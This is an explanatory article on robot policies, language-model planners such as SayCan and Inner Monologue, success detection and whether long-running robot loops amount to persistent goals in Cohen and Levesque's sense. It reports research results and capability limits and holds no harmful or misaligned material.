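# Planners, memory and long-running loops in robots, and whether they create persistent goals

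## What does a robot policy do, and what does it lack between tasks?

A robot policy is a learned function that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, to the robot's next movements. Engineers train policies mostly on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, or by letting a robot try things and rewarding success. A good policy can fold a shirt or clear away a plate on request. Most policies carry out one short instruction like these, then stop and keep no memory of the task.

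Since 2022 researchers have built policies into larger systems. A language model picks the next step, a program runs that step and reports the result, a memory stores what happened, and sometimes a scheduler starts new jobs without a person asking. SayCan, which Google researchers built in 2022 to choose among a robot's short skills, was an early example. Some of these systems work for hours, and some propose their own tasks. Such robots may have goals, but it is easy to mistake a program that nobody has switched off for a lasting goal. The policy alone is the simplest case, and it keeps very little between tasks.

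### One command, from camera to stop

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the cup in the sink. Software passes that sentence to the policy, along with the current camera images and usually the positions of the robot's joints. In most recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of text and images, and training it further on robot data to produce motor commands. The earlier training helps the robot recognize the cup even if that cup never appeared in the robot data.

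Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a typical recent VLA. The company trained it on thousands of tasks performed by a two-armed tabletop robot, a pair of industrial-style arms and a humanoid, and on text, images and video from the internet. The same model controls all three robots, turning short and medium-length instructions into movement.

Each output covers only a small part of the task. Many policies produce an action chunk, a short run of commands, perhaps a second's worth, that give target positions for the joints and the gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the policy computes another chunk from those pictures and the same instruction. If the cup has slipped, the next chunk differs because the pictures differ. The gripper opens over the sink after many such rounds.

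The policy receives the sentence as an input on every round. If someone replaces it halfway through with "wipe the counter", the next chunk will be about the counter, and the policy will have no tendency to come back for the cup later. Some policies carry a little more from round to round. A few receive recent frames along with the current one, and the Google DeepMind model can write short notes in plain language before it moves ("move the gripper to the left"), which become part of its input. But these notes disappear when the run ends unless someone builds a place to keep them.

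Roboticists call one such run an episode. It begins when the policy receives an instruction and ends when the robot stops or someone resets it. The policy's learned parameters are usually the same after an episode as before, so a robot that has put away a hundred cups computes its movements with the same function it used for the first.

### Who decides that the cup is in the sink?

A policy often cannot end an episode itself, so something else has to. Huang, Xia and colleagues at Google (2022) measured how much this matters in *Inner Monologue*, where they compared a language-model planner with CLIPort, a policy that looks at a tabletop and chooses one pick and one place at a time. They trained CLIPort directly on whole instructions and tested it in simulation on a table of blocks and bowls, with random noise in the camera image, the policy's choices and the final placement. Because CLIPort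 "does not terminate spontaneously", they ran it in two ways. In one, it always made 15 moves. In the other, an oracle (a part of the simulator with access to the table's true state) stopped it as soon as the task was complete.

On "pick and place" instructions, CLIPort succeeded in 24% of 50 episodes with the fixed 15 moves and in 74% with the oracle, so a stop signal alone removed about two thirds of the failures. Without it, the policy probably kept moving blocks after it had placed them correctly, undoing its work. Success also rose on other instructions from its training, from 32% to 94% for putting all the blocks in a named bowl and from 2% to 32% for stacking them.

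The oracle somewhat overstates the policy's ability. It stops CLIPort as soon as the table looks right, so an arrangement that CLIPort reached by luck and would have ruined with its next move counts as a success. A stop signal also can't supply an ability the policy lacks. CLIPort scored zero, with or without the oracle, on four kinds of instruction that were absent from its training.

This result is also from 2022 and involves blocks in a simulator, and newer models are better at detecting when a step is done. Google DeepMind reports that its VLA can detect success or failure when it reasons in words before acting. In the company's full system, however, a second model, called an orchestrator or planner, determines whether a step has succeeded and when to start the next one. In simpler set-ups, a time limit or a person pressing a button triggers the next step.

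A policy's failure to stop when a task is done also matters to the question of lasting goals. To pursue a target until it is reached, a system needs to be able to tell when it has been reached. A policy that keeps shuffling blocks after the job is done has a habit of moving blocks in a certain direction, which is weaker than a goal.

### What can outlast an episode

People who say that a robot "keeps going" may mean any of four things, and a robot can have some of them without the others.

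One is a running process. The software is still on, the cameras are still streaming and the robot is ready for the next command. A claim such as "the robot ran for ten hours" usually refers to this, which is very little evidence of purpose. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), a computer science thesis on the logic of intention, points out that a common definition of a software agent is broad enough to include thermostats and the background programs on a Unix machine.

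A robot may also keep information between tasks, such as a map of the kitchen or a record that the blue cup went into the dishwasher on Tuesday. Such records make later tasks easier, but they don't by themselves give the robot a goal.

A standing instruction tells a robot to keep some condition true, such as "keep the sink empty", or to respond whenever something happens, such as "if anyone leaves a cup on the table, take it to the kitchen". The robot never finishes it. The instruction is usually stored as a line of text that a program reads at intervals until someone deletes it.

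The strongest of the four is a persistent goal, a target that the system keeps pursuing until it believes that the target has been reached, that it can't be reached, or that the reason for adopting it no longer holds. If an obstacle or a distraction interrupts the system, it looks for another way or comes back later.

A reset can end the process but leave the standing instruction on disk for the next start. A process can run for a week without ever containing a target more than ten seconds ahead. A persistent goal could in principle survive a crash if the system saved it and resumed it after restarting. So evidence for one of the four is not automatically evidence for another, and long running times in particular are poor evidence for goals.

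### Cohen and Levesque's definition

The idea of a persistent goal comes from the logic of rational agents, where Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave it a formal definition in 1990. They wanted to explain intention as a kind of commitment, since a mere preference can vanish at any moment and so gives no guide to what an agent will do next. Creel sets out their formula, which in words instead of logical symbols looks like this for an agent x and a state of affairs p:

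```
P-GOAL(x, p) =
    GOAL(x, later p)
    and BELIEVES(x, not p)
    and BEFORE( BELIEVES(x, p) or BELIEVES(x, never p),
                not GOAL(x, later p) )
```

"Later p" means that p is false now and will be true at some point. "BEFORE(a, b)" means that if b ever comes about, a comes about first. So the agent aims at p, believes that p is not yet true, and will keep aiming at p at least until it believes that p is true or never will be.

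An agent like this is hard to call off. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, describe it as "fanatically" committed, and their version of the definition adds a third way out. It includes a further condition q, which stands for the agent's reason for having the goal:

```
P-GOAL(x, p, q) =
    BELIEVES(x, not p)
    and GOAL(x, eventually p)
    and UNTIL( BELIEVES(x, p) or BELIEVES(x, never p)
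                              or BELIEVES(x, not q),
               GOAL(x, eventually p) )
```

Here the agent keeps the goal p until it believes that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q is false. Logicians say that the goal is relativised to q. Typically q is another goal, which makes p a subgoal that the agent can drop once it no longer has the larger goal.

Suppose a robot sets out to fetch a cup for Ana. The target p is that Ana has the cup, and the reason q is that Ana wants it. The robot goes around a chair blocking the hallway, finds the shelf empty, and looks in the dishwasher. Its behavior so far fits both definitions, and then Ana calls out "never mind".

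Under the first definition, the robot still brings Ana the unwanted cup, because she does not have one yet and getting one to her is still possible. Under the relativised definition, "never mind" gives the robot grounds to believe that q is false, so it may drop the goal but does not have to. It would have to drop the goal if it believed the goal was impossible, because under this logic an agent cannot aim at something it believes impossible. A designer who wants the robot to turn back whenever it believes q is false has to add a rule for that.

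Ana might also leave the house without saying anything, so that the robot no longer knows whether anyone wants the cup. It does not believe that q is false, so by the 1990 formula it carries on. Cohen and Galescu (2023) later loosened this rule in *Eva*, where an agent can drop the goal as soon as it no longer believes q, even if it does not believe that q is false. This small change determines whether a household robot stops when it loses track of what people want.

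Eva, a conversational system rather than a robot, is a working example of persistence. It helps people with errands such as booking a vaccination, and it stores its persistent goals explicitly as logical formulas. In a sample conversation, Eva asks the user's age. When the user asks why, Eva explains, then apologises and asks for the age again. This return to the question after a digression is how a persistent goal appears in the system's behaviour.

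By comparison, the policy from the beginning might have moved the arm halfway to the cup when Ana says "never mind". If software passes her words on as a new instruction, the arm will do whatever the policy's training happens to have linked to that phrase. If Ana presses a stop button, the arm stops. In neither case has the policy given up a goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense, because nothing in it connected the movements with Ana's wanting a cup.

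Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal needs some care when the agent is a machine, because it covers only things the agent believes are not yet true, and because holding a goal is different from working on it. "Keep the sink empty" is a maintenance goal. While the sink is empty, there is no persistent goal in the formal sense, though a new one might arise with every dirty cup. Creel recounts an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German politician, should be on top of Mount Everest. Someone could hold that goal forever without acting on it, yet a theorem in Cohen and Levesque's theory implied that Kohl would get there. Singh was objecting to the theorem, but his example also shows why, in a robot, one should look for actual pursuit, including fresh attempts after a failure, as well as a stored target.

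Cohen and Galescu decline to say whether a machine really believes anything, and say only that Eva behaves as though it has intentions. That seems enough for robots too. "The robot believes Ana has the cup" can mean that the system holds a record of this and acts on it. One can then ask an engineer where the system stores its target and the reason for it, and what the robot does when either record changes.

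### AI as a set of services

On this account, a bare policy looks much more like a tool than like an agent with plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI in general could stay that way. He proposed thinking of powerful AI in terms of services, which he defined as "tasks performed to serve a client", rather than as a single mind pursuing its own ends. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the translated text is produced, however much knowledge of history or chemistry the system contains. Complex services combine narrower ones, some of which coordinate the others. Drexler also separated learning from competence, since a released system can be fixed software that uses its skills without learning anything further. He added that training on human-like tasks in human-like surroundings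 need not produce human-like goals.

Generalist robot policies seem to fit this picture well. They have broad skills but apply them to one request at a time, and each request comes from outside the policy. In Google DeepMind's system, the orchestrator uses the VLA as a tool. Google DeepMind gives the example of a user who asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The orchestrator checks the weather forecast and tells the VLA to put the rain jacket in the luggage, without mentioning London. The VLA then breaks that instruction into movements of a few seconds each.

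Drexler thought the services picture still left room for trouble. He noted that people could combine services into something that behaves like a single agent, and that flexible action in the physical world carries its own risks. He also observed that software, unlike a person, need not build up state over time or pursue anything beyond the immediate task. Engineers have been adding both accumulated state and longer-term targets to robots. A planner with an order to keep the kitchen tidy might call a policy forty times in an afternoon and keep a record of what it has done. It builds up state, and its target lies well beyond the next grasp. Does the combined system have a persistent goal, one it would return to after an interruption and give up only for the right reasons, or is it still a set of short services that a program calls in turn, with all the persistence in a text file that anyone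 can edit?

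## How does a language model chain short skills into a long task?

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that connects a large language model to a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. SayCan has very few parts, which makes it a good first case for asking whether a planner gives a robot a goal. The language model is the planner. It chooses among skills, short behaviours that each have a text label such as "pick up the sponge". An ordinary program, the outer loop, calls the planner, runs the chosen skill and calls the planner again.

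SayCan never acts on text that the language model composes freely. The program supplies a fixed list of labels and gets a score for each one. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives two replies to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" that show the trouble with carrying out whatever a model writes. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, suggested a vacuum cleaner, and Google's FLAN apologised for the spill. Neither reply is any use to a robot that can only drive around, pick things up and put them down.

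### Two scores for each skill

The first score comes from the language model. The program gives the model a prompt, or input text, that opens with worked examples in which a person asks for something and a robot answers with a numbered list of steps ending in "done". The prompt ends with the person's new request, which has no answer yet. The program tries each label as the next line and records how probable the model rates it. After a request about a spill, "find a sponge" is a more likely first line than "pick up the apple".

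The language model estimates the probability of a skill's label as text. SayCan treats this as the probability that the skill is the right next step, which works fairly well but makes the planner sensitive to wording. Ahn and colleagues found that writing "a" instead of "an" in a label could cause problems, and that mentioning apples too often in the prompt's examples skewed the scores for apples.

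The second score is the affordance, the estimated probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's present situation. For picking things up, it comes from a learned value function, a network that takes in the camera image and the label. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't. A value function predicts average future reward, so with only these two possible rewards, its output estimates the chance of success. The researchers corrected the raw outputs by hand, treating values below 0.2 as impossible and values above 0.5 as certain, and rescaling those in between.

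The other affordances are cruder. The affordance for driving to a place depends on distance, apparently on a scale that runs to 100 metres, so every spot in a kitchen scores close to 1. The one for putting an object down is always 1, because the researchers found that the language model already planned to put things down only after picking them up. In the main tests, only the picking skills had learned affordances.

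SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the largest product:

```
chosen skill = the skill k that maximises  L(k) × A(k)

L(k) = P( label k comes next | instruction, labels chosen so far )
A(k) = P( skill k succeeds   | robot's present situation )
```

The multiplication assumes that a skill makes no progress on the request if it fails, and makes progress with probability L(k) if it succeeds. The product is then proportional to the chance that running the skill makes progress on the request.

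### One choice, with numbers

In the spilled drink example, the robot is on the far side of the kitchen with no sponge in view. The numbers below are invented, and the language model assigns the rest of its probability to other labels.

| Label | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.097 |
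| done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The language model gives its highest score to "pick up the sponge", which makes sense as text because sponges clean up spills. But no sponge is visible in the camera image, so the value function gives that skill almost no chance of success. "Find a sponge" therefore has the highest combined score by a wide margin. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) shows a real run in which the affordance scores overrode the language model's in this way.

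The robot drives to the sponge without searching for it, because Ahn and colleagues had given the system the locations of all the objects. The program then writes "1. find a sponge" into the blank answer and scores every label again. Now the sponge is in view, so "pick up the sponge" might get 0.80 from the language model and 0.80 from the value function, for a product of 0.64. The program runs that skill, adds it as line 2, and goes on to "bring it to you". On the fourth round, "done" has the highest product and the loop ends. The person still has to wipe up the drink because the robot has no skill for wiping.

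### How "done" gets its score

The language model scores the label "done" in the same way as the others. But "done" doesn't correspond to a skill, so there is no chance of success to estimate. Ahn and colleagues gave it a fixed affordance of 0.1 so that the loop would end if the robot had no feasible skill left.

The low affordance value for "done" also biases the robot toward continuing. Driving across the kitchen has an affordance near 1, so the robot selects "done" instead only if the language model assigns "done" about ten times the probability.

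Whether the language model ends a plan with "done" depends largely on the examples in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues tested this in a text-only simulator with 50 instructions. With no examples, the planner found the right steps for about half of the instructions, but it found them and then ended with "done" for only 10% of all instructions. One example raised the 10% to 64%, and the full set of 17 raised it to 88%.

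Neither number reflects the state of the kitchen. The affordance of "done" is 0.1 whether the sponge is in the person's hand or still on the counter. SayCan can choose "done" because the list of steps looks complete or because no other skill looks likely to work. Cohen and Levesque's agent may drop a goal in either case, but it must first believe that the goal is achieved or that it is impossible. SayCan outputs "done" without recording which reason applied.

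### The tests

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions, using PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They ran these in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and again in a real office kitchen. Three people judged whether the chosen steps could achieve each instruction and, separately, whether the robot had achieved it. Two votes out of three counted as a success.

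| Instructions | Mock kitchen: plan / execution | Real kitchen: plan / execution | Plan without affordances (mock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% / 74% | 81% / 60% | 67% |
| Needing one skill (15) | 100% / 100% | 93% / 87% | 73% |
| Varying the robot's starting situation (11) | 64% / 55% | 64% / 55% | 18% |
| Long-horizon (15) | 73% / 47% | 73% / 47% | 67% |

The affordances cut planning errors from 33% to 16% overall. The largest gain, from 2 to 7 correct plans out of 11, came on instructions that varied the robot's starting situation, where the right first step depends on what the robot is holding or where it is standing. On the 15 long tasks, the affordances led to only one more correct plan. Knowing what the robot can do right now does little to help it keep track of a request with several parts.

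The researchers also gave each of the 101 full requests straight to the policy, with no planner, and it completed none of them. Unfamiliar phrasing was probably enough to make it fail, regardless of length, since it failed even on requests that needed a single skill. When the researchers matched each request to the nearest command in a known list, the policy completed 60% of the single-skill requests but none of those that needed more than one. With the planner, it completed most of the multi-skill requests.

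The robot sometimes failed even when its plan was correct. On the long tasks, 11 of 15 plans were correct, but only 7 runs succeeded. Small failure rates compound over a chain of skills. If each of eight skills works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 66% of the time. In a separate test with drawers, every plan was correct, but only a third of the runs succeeded, mostly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

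These figures are for 2022 technology, and better language models improved them even within the project. With FLAN as the planner, the same loop planned 70% of the instructions correctly and executed 61%. Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised the share of long tasks planned correctly from 47% to 73%, with the robot's skills unchanged.

### One object out of two

Early stopping caused most of the failures on long tasks. When asked for two things, the robot would bring the first, and then "done" would score higher than the skills needed to fetch the second. This finding rests on only four wrong plans across fifteen long instructions, but it fits how the planner works.

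Fetching one object takes four steps: find it, pick it up, bring it, put it down. At the fifth line of the list, a plan for one object should therefore end, while a plan for two should continue. Ahn and colleagues' prompt includes eleven examples that reach a fifth line, of which six have "done" there and five go on to a second object. A language model that continues the pattern of its examples could easily go either way. In one successful nine-step run, the planner came close to stopping at step 5. In another run, with two sodas, the language model's scores could have ended the run after the first can, but the affordances kept it going.

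The request for both objects was still in the prompt, directly above a list of steps that mentioned only the first. The planner had all the information it needed, but no part of the program compared the request with the list or with the room.

A longer prompt may help keep the robot from stopping early. In Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan* demonstration, the language model first writes a sentence interpreting the request. When a person who has just worked out asks for a drink and a snack, that sentence includes a water bottle and an apple. After the robot has put down the water, "find an apple" has a combined score of 1.00 and "done" has 0.00. Naming both items in advance probably makes it easier for the model to recognise that the task is unfinished. But these are demonstration runs, so they are only weak evidence of how often this version still stopped early.

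When SayCan stopped early, it had not formed a judgment about whether the person had both objects, so it had nothing to revise when the person was left with one. The early stop could still be defended as goal-like if "the robot believes it has finished" only means that the system holds a record of finishing and acts on it. SayCan would then have pursued a target until it mistakenly believed it had reached it, but it had no such belief apart from the stopping itself.

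### Where the goal is during a run

While SayCan runs, the goal is the line in the prompt that contains the person's request. The language model's parameters and the skills don't change during the run. The value function receives the label of one skill at a time and never receives the request.

Google released code for a simulated arm that moves blocks on a table, and a copy appears online as *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*. One text variable holds the examples, followed by the instruction, and the loop appends each chosen step to it. The loop ends when "done" is the chosen step or after five rounds. The sample task, putting four blocks in different corners, needs four moves and a "done", so it uses all five rounds. A task that needed six moves would stop after five, unfinished. The code also has a function for scoring the robot's success,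 but it always returns zero, and a programmer's comment there reads "TODO: check did the robot follow text instructions?"

Unlike the bare policy, the combined system keeps the request in the prompt, so the program can go back to it after each skill and choose the next one. The robot can put down a can, drive away and fetch a sponge, all to carry out a single request made several minutes earlier. But if someone replaced the request halfway through, the robot would follow the new one and never return to the old one, just as the bare policy would.

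The list of steps below the request is a simple task memory, a record of what the system has done so far on the current task. It records which skills the system chose, but not whether they worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, the program still writes "pick up the sponge", and the most likely next line is still "bring it to you". Driving has an affordance near 1, so the robot may well drive to you with an empty gripper, carry out the put-down step and finish with "done". Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high affordance.

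After the system selects "done", the next request starts with the same examples and an empty list of steps. The objects are still wherever the robot left them. If Ana asked for a soda and a tea but got only the soda, the robot will not bring the tea later, because no part of the system still contains her request.

### Planners before language models

The outer loop is much older than this. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that pushed boxes between rooms. Its planner, STRIPS, had a description of each action that listed what must be true beforehand and which facts the action removes and adds. A person gave the goal as a statement in logic, such as "box 1 is next to box 2, and box 2 is next to box 3", and STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would make it true.

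A second program, PLANEX1, carried out the plan, as described in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971). It began every round by checking whether the goal already held in the robot's model of the world. If not, it searched backwards through the plan for the latest step whose requirements were met, and ran that one. If no step qualified, it called STRIPS to make a new plan. In Fikes's example scenario, the robot bumps into a box missing from its model and tries another route. It then skips a push because two boxes are already touching, and when it finds a door closed, it plans a way around through two other doors.

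PLANEX1 fits Cohen and Levesque's definition better than SayCan does. It stored the target separately from the plan, stopped when it could prove the target was true, and tried again after failures. Its world was far simpler, though. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) points out that STRIPS assumed only the robot's own actions changed the world, and that the monitor made no allowance for faulty sensors.

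Later researchers combined this kind of planning with geometry and called it task and motion planning. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to put a pot on a burner where a kettle is standing. No grasp or path will work while the kettle is there, so the planner has to add a step to move it first. SayCan's affordances can mark a skill as unlikely to succeed, but they can't identify the object in the way. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, solved simulated kitchen problems that took about 100 pick or place operations, while the longest run on SayCan's project page has 16 steps.

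SayCan improved on these planners by accepting requests in everyday language. A person could say "I spilled my drink" without knowing any logic, and no engineer had to define what counts as helping with a spill. But SayCan lost the explicit check on the goal. Within months, Huang and colleagues restored part of that check by reporting the results of each skill back to the planner.

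## What changes when the planner sees the results of its actions?

SayCan's planner received no feedback on whether a skill had worked. Huang and colleagues built Inner Monologue to fix this. After each skill, the program adds a line to the prompt describing what happened, and the language model reads that line before choosing the next skill. The researchers did not train the language model further, so all its information about the run comes from the prompt.

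The added lines can hold three kinds of feedback. Success detection gives a yes or no on whether the last skill worked. Passive scene description is anything the program reports at every step without a request from the planner, such as a list of objects in view. Active scene description is the answer to a question from the planner. In one kitchen version, the language model ended each step with either "and continue" or "and ask". After "and ask", it generated a free-form question, and a person answered.

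In a simulated version with blocks and bowls, the scene description covered the whole task. The language model first turned the request into a list of target conditions, such as "Yellow block is in the blue bowl". After every move, the program checked each condition against the simulator and wrote the ones that were true into the prompt. A condition could therefore drop off the list of those met if the robot knocked a block out of place. In one of the prompt's worked examples, this happens with a cyan block, and the robot goes back for it.

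This brings back the kind of goal check that PLANEX1 made, and it helped. When the task was to put blocks in bowls of the same colour, the robot succeeded in 56% of 50 episodes with only a list of objects, 70% with success detection added, and 82% with a list of achieved conditions instead. On a few tasks, the added feedback made almost no difference. The success rate for gathering all the blocks at one side of the table stayed at about 30% whatever information the planner received, so the failures probably came from the robot's movements.

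### One missed grasp

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a person asks the kitchen robot for a drink from the table. The robot drives over, and the program lists a coke and a lime soda. The planner generates a question about what kind of drink the person would like, and the person requests something with caffeine. The planner then selects "pick up coke", but the grasp fails.

A success detector now compares camera images from before and after the skill. The detector is a neural network built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, and it estimates the probability that the robot did what the skill's label describes. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program writes "success: no" under the step. Then it scores all the labels again, as SayCan does. The most likely line after "pick up coke" alone is "bring it to you", but the failure report makes a second "pick up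 coke" the most likely. The robot tries again, gets the can, delivers it and finishes with "done".

A retry is enough here because the can is still on the table. If someone had taken it away during the first attempt, "Success: no" would indicate that the grasp failed but not why. A second attempt would then look as sensible as before, although the affordance for grasping a missing can should be low. If the scene line also no longer included a coke, the planner would have a reason to look elsewhere.

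Inner Monologue keeps every failure on record for the rest of the run because the program only adds to the prompt. Other loops keep less. *SDA-PLANNER* (2025) gives the example of a planner that works one action at a time, fails to pick up a tomato, and keeps trying without re-evaluating. *EMHO* (2026) describes a method for automatically improving the outer loop using records of past runs. Some of the resulting changes show the planner several recent failures, which it would otherwise lose after one round, and add an instruction not to simply repeat a failed attempt. A few lines of code and text around the model can therefore affect how stubborn or inventive a robot looks after a failure.

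### On the table and in the kitchen

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a real arm with two tasks, running each ten times. The first was to finish a tower of three blocks, two of which were already stacked. The bottom block was hidden at first, so a planner that relied on its first observation would account for only two blocks. The second was to sort toy fruit and bottles onto separate plates. Because the arm rarely missed, the researchers added random errors to its movements to create failures it had to recover from.

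| What the planner could read | Finish the tower | Sort fruit and bottles | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, once at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Objects, after every step | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Objects at the start, success after every step | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Objects and success, after every step | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Either kind of feedback alone roughly doubled the success rate, and together they took it to 90%. That makes sense, because a run can fail in two separate ways. The planner leaves the hidden block out of the plan if it isn't told the block is there, and it doesn't pick up a dropped block again if it isn't told about the drop. For the sorting task, the program also listed the objects the robot had already moved to a plate. The planner needed this list to stop at the right time. Stopping too early was SayCan's main fault on long tasks.

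The kitchen test consisted of 120 evaluations using SayCan's robot and setting. In some runs, people tried to make a skill fail by interfering while it was running.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success feedback | With success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Driving and picking up | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Picking up objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
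| Driving and picking up, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

With interference, SayCan completed almost no tasks. On tasks that combined driving with picking up, such as throwing away a soda, its success rate was 0%. Success feedback raised the rate to 25%, and adding object feedback raised it to 75%. The individual figures are uncertain because the 120 runs covered 18 combinations of system, task and condition, an average of fewer than seven runs each. But the full system did better than SayCan on every task in every condition.

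In the kitchen, a person supplied the object feedback by listing what the robot's camera could see, so the 60.4% result depended on a human observer. The 48.7% result used the automatic success detector and is a fairer measure of what the robot could do by itself in 2022. Huang and colleagues also tried two automatic object recognisers on ten kitchen episodes. One missed 28% of the objects. The other missed fewer, but only about 40% of the objects it reported were really there.

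A newer experiment, reported in *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026), separates the value of checking from the value of a good plan. A robot arm had to put three pieces of fruit in a bowl. While it was holding the second piece, a person took the fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. In one version of the system, a vision-language model wrote out the steps. In another, the model wrote a formal description of the task, with a precise goal and the expected effects of each action, much as in STRIPS, and a conventional planning program worked out the steps. Both versions carried on as though the fruit were still in the gripper, and they scored about the same. The full system used the same formal plan but checked the camera image after each action for the expected effects. It detected the loss, made a new plan and finished the job.

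### When the robot is wrong about having succeeded

Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal depends on what an agent believes, so if the detector wrongly reports success, a robot can abandon an unfinished job and still count as having pursued it properly. If the detector wrongly reports failure, the robot keeps working on something that is already done. Huang and colleagues describe both errors. False reports of failure led to extra attempts, and false reports of success left the planner with incorrect information about the kitchen.

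They added a second network to reduce the false successes. It takes the same two images and predicts which of the robot's skills would explain the change. The program accepts a success only if the first network is confident and the second predicts the skill the robot was attempting. *PaLM-E* (2023), which presents a later Google model that takes in images as well as text, compares similar detectors on failure detection using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A CLIP-based detector scored 0.65, a version with the extra check scored 0.89, and PaLM-E itself scored 0.91.

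Those scores come from a single robot environment, and detectors do much worse when the robot, the camera and the task all vary. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 vision-language models could tell from recordings if a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing earns 0.50. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. The models did well when the answer depended on whether an object had visibly moved, but were close to guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made contact, as with a peg that stops just short of its hole. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks.

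Their analysis of one strong model's reasoning also found that the model tended to assume success when the images were unclear. *Guardian* (2025), which introduces a model trained to detect robot failures, reports a similar imbalance. The model correctly recognised 91% of successful attempts but only 76% of failed ones, so it mistook about a quarter of the failures for successes. On the wider collection of recordings in *FailBench*, its balanced accuracy was 0.63.

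A detector can still be very good in familiar surroundings. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained one that reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by a robot model included in its training data. On robots and laboratories outside that data, it ranked successes above failures slightly less well than the model Chen had started from. Special training may therefore provide a reliable signal for a household robot that will do the same forty tasks in the same kitchen, but designers of a general-purpose robot should not count on it.

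Some failures can be detected from data other than camera images. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) looks only at simulated episodes that the robot's own check had marked as successful, and tries to identify the ones that had failed. Data from the robot's joints revealed almost all the false successes when the task was to transfer an object, but only some when the task was to insert one, where reliable detection also required vision.

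Mistaking a success for a failure can also be just as disabling. Guo and colleagues found that their system almost never completed a sorting task when GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, did all the checking and planning. A common fault was that the model classified the gripper as empty after a successful grasp. It got 58% of such checks right on a separate set of test questions, and because placing three objects takes six checks, errors accumulate quickly. Gemini 3 Flash answered all of the same questions correctly. Its score of 0.77 in *FailBench* was lower, which makes sense because it is much easier to see whether a gripper holds an apple than whether a connector has clicked into place.

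Google's more recent robot-planning models watch the task as it happens. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes success detection as the basis for deciding whether to retry or move to the next stage of the plan. The model's successor follows live video, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it can find the moment when an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It is much less accurate at judging how far along a task is, choosing the right band out of five (from 0–20% to 80–100%) 57.4% of the time.

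### Changed orders, a request to stop and a heavy block

Huang and colleagues found that planners sometimes ignored feedback even when it was correct, and proposed skills for objects that weren't there. The planners also did several things that had no similar example in the prompt, and three of these look a good deal like the behaviour of an agent with lasting goals.

In the first, a person asked the kitchen robot to throw away the snack on a nearby counter. The planner chose to go to the counter and ask what snacks were there. The person then changed their mind and wanted something on the table thrown away, so the planner switched to the table. When the person told it to "finish your previous task", it went back to the counter, learned that an apple and a bag of chips were there, took the apple to the trash and ended with "done".

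The planner could return to the original request because it was still a few lines up in the prompt. Nothing marked that request as interrupted, and no part of the program would have brought it up again. The person supplied both aims and the decision to go back. Eva, by contrast, repeated its question about the user's age without a reminder. In another run, in the simulator, a person waited until the robot had put a yellow block in the yellow bowl, then asked for all the blocks to go in the red one instead. The planner wrote a new list of target conditions and soon noted that the yellow block was in the wrong place. It showed no sign of still pursuing the earlier goal, even though it had just achieved part of it.

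When a person said "please stop", the planner output "done". A robot should do this if it is meant to drop a goal when the reason for it disappears, as when Ana says "never mind". The person supplied the new aim of stopping, and the request stayed in the prompt as text below the original task. But as in SayCan, "done" leaves no record of why the task ended, so a later program that read only the list of steps could not tell a cancelled task from a completed one. The stop also depended on the language model ranking "done" as the most likely next line, so it is less dependable than a switch that cuts power to the arm.

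In the example that comes closest to persistence, a person asked a simulated robot to put any two blocks in the purple bowl. The robot put in a red block, then tried a purple one that the researchers had made too heavy to lift. The planner generated a step to find a lighter block, and the robot picked up a blue one and completed the task. Huang and colleagues present this as the system proposing a goal of its own after the old one became infeasible.

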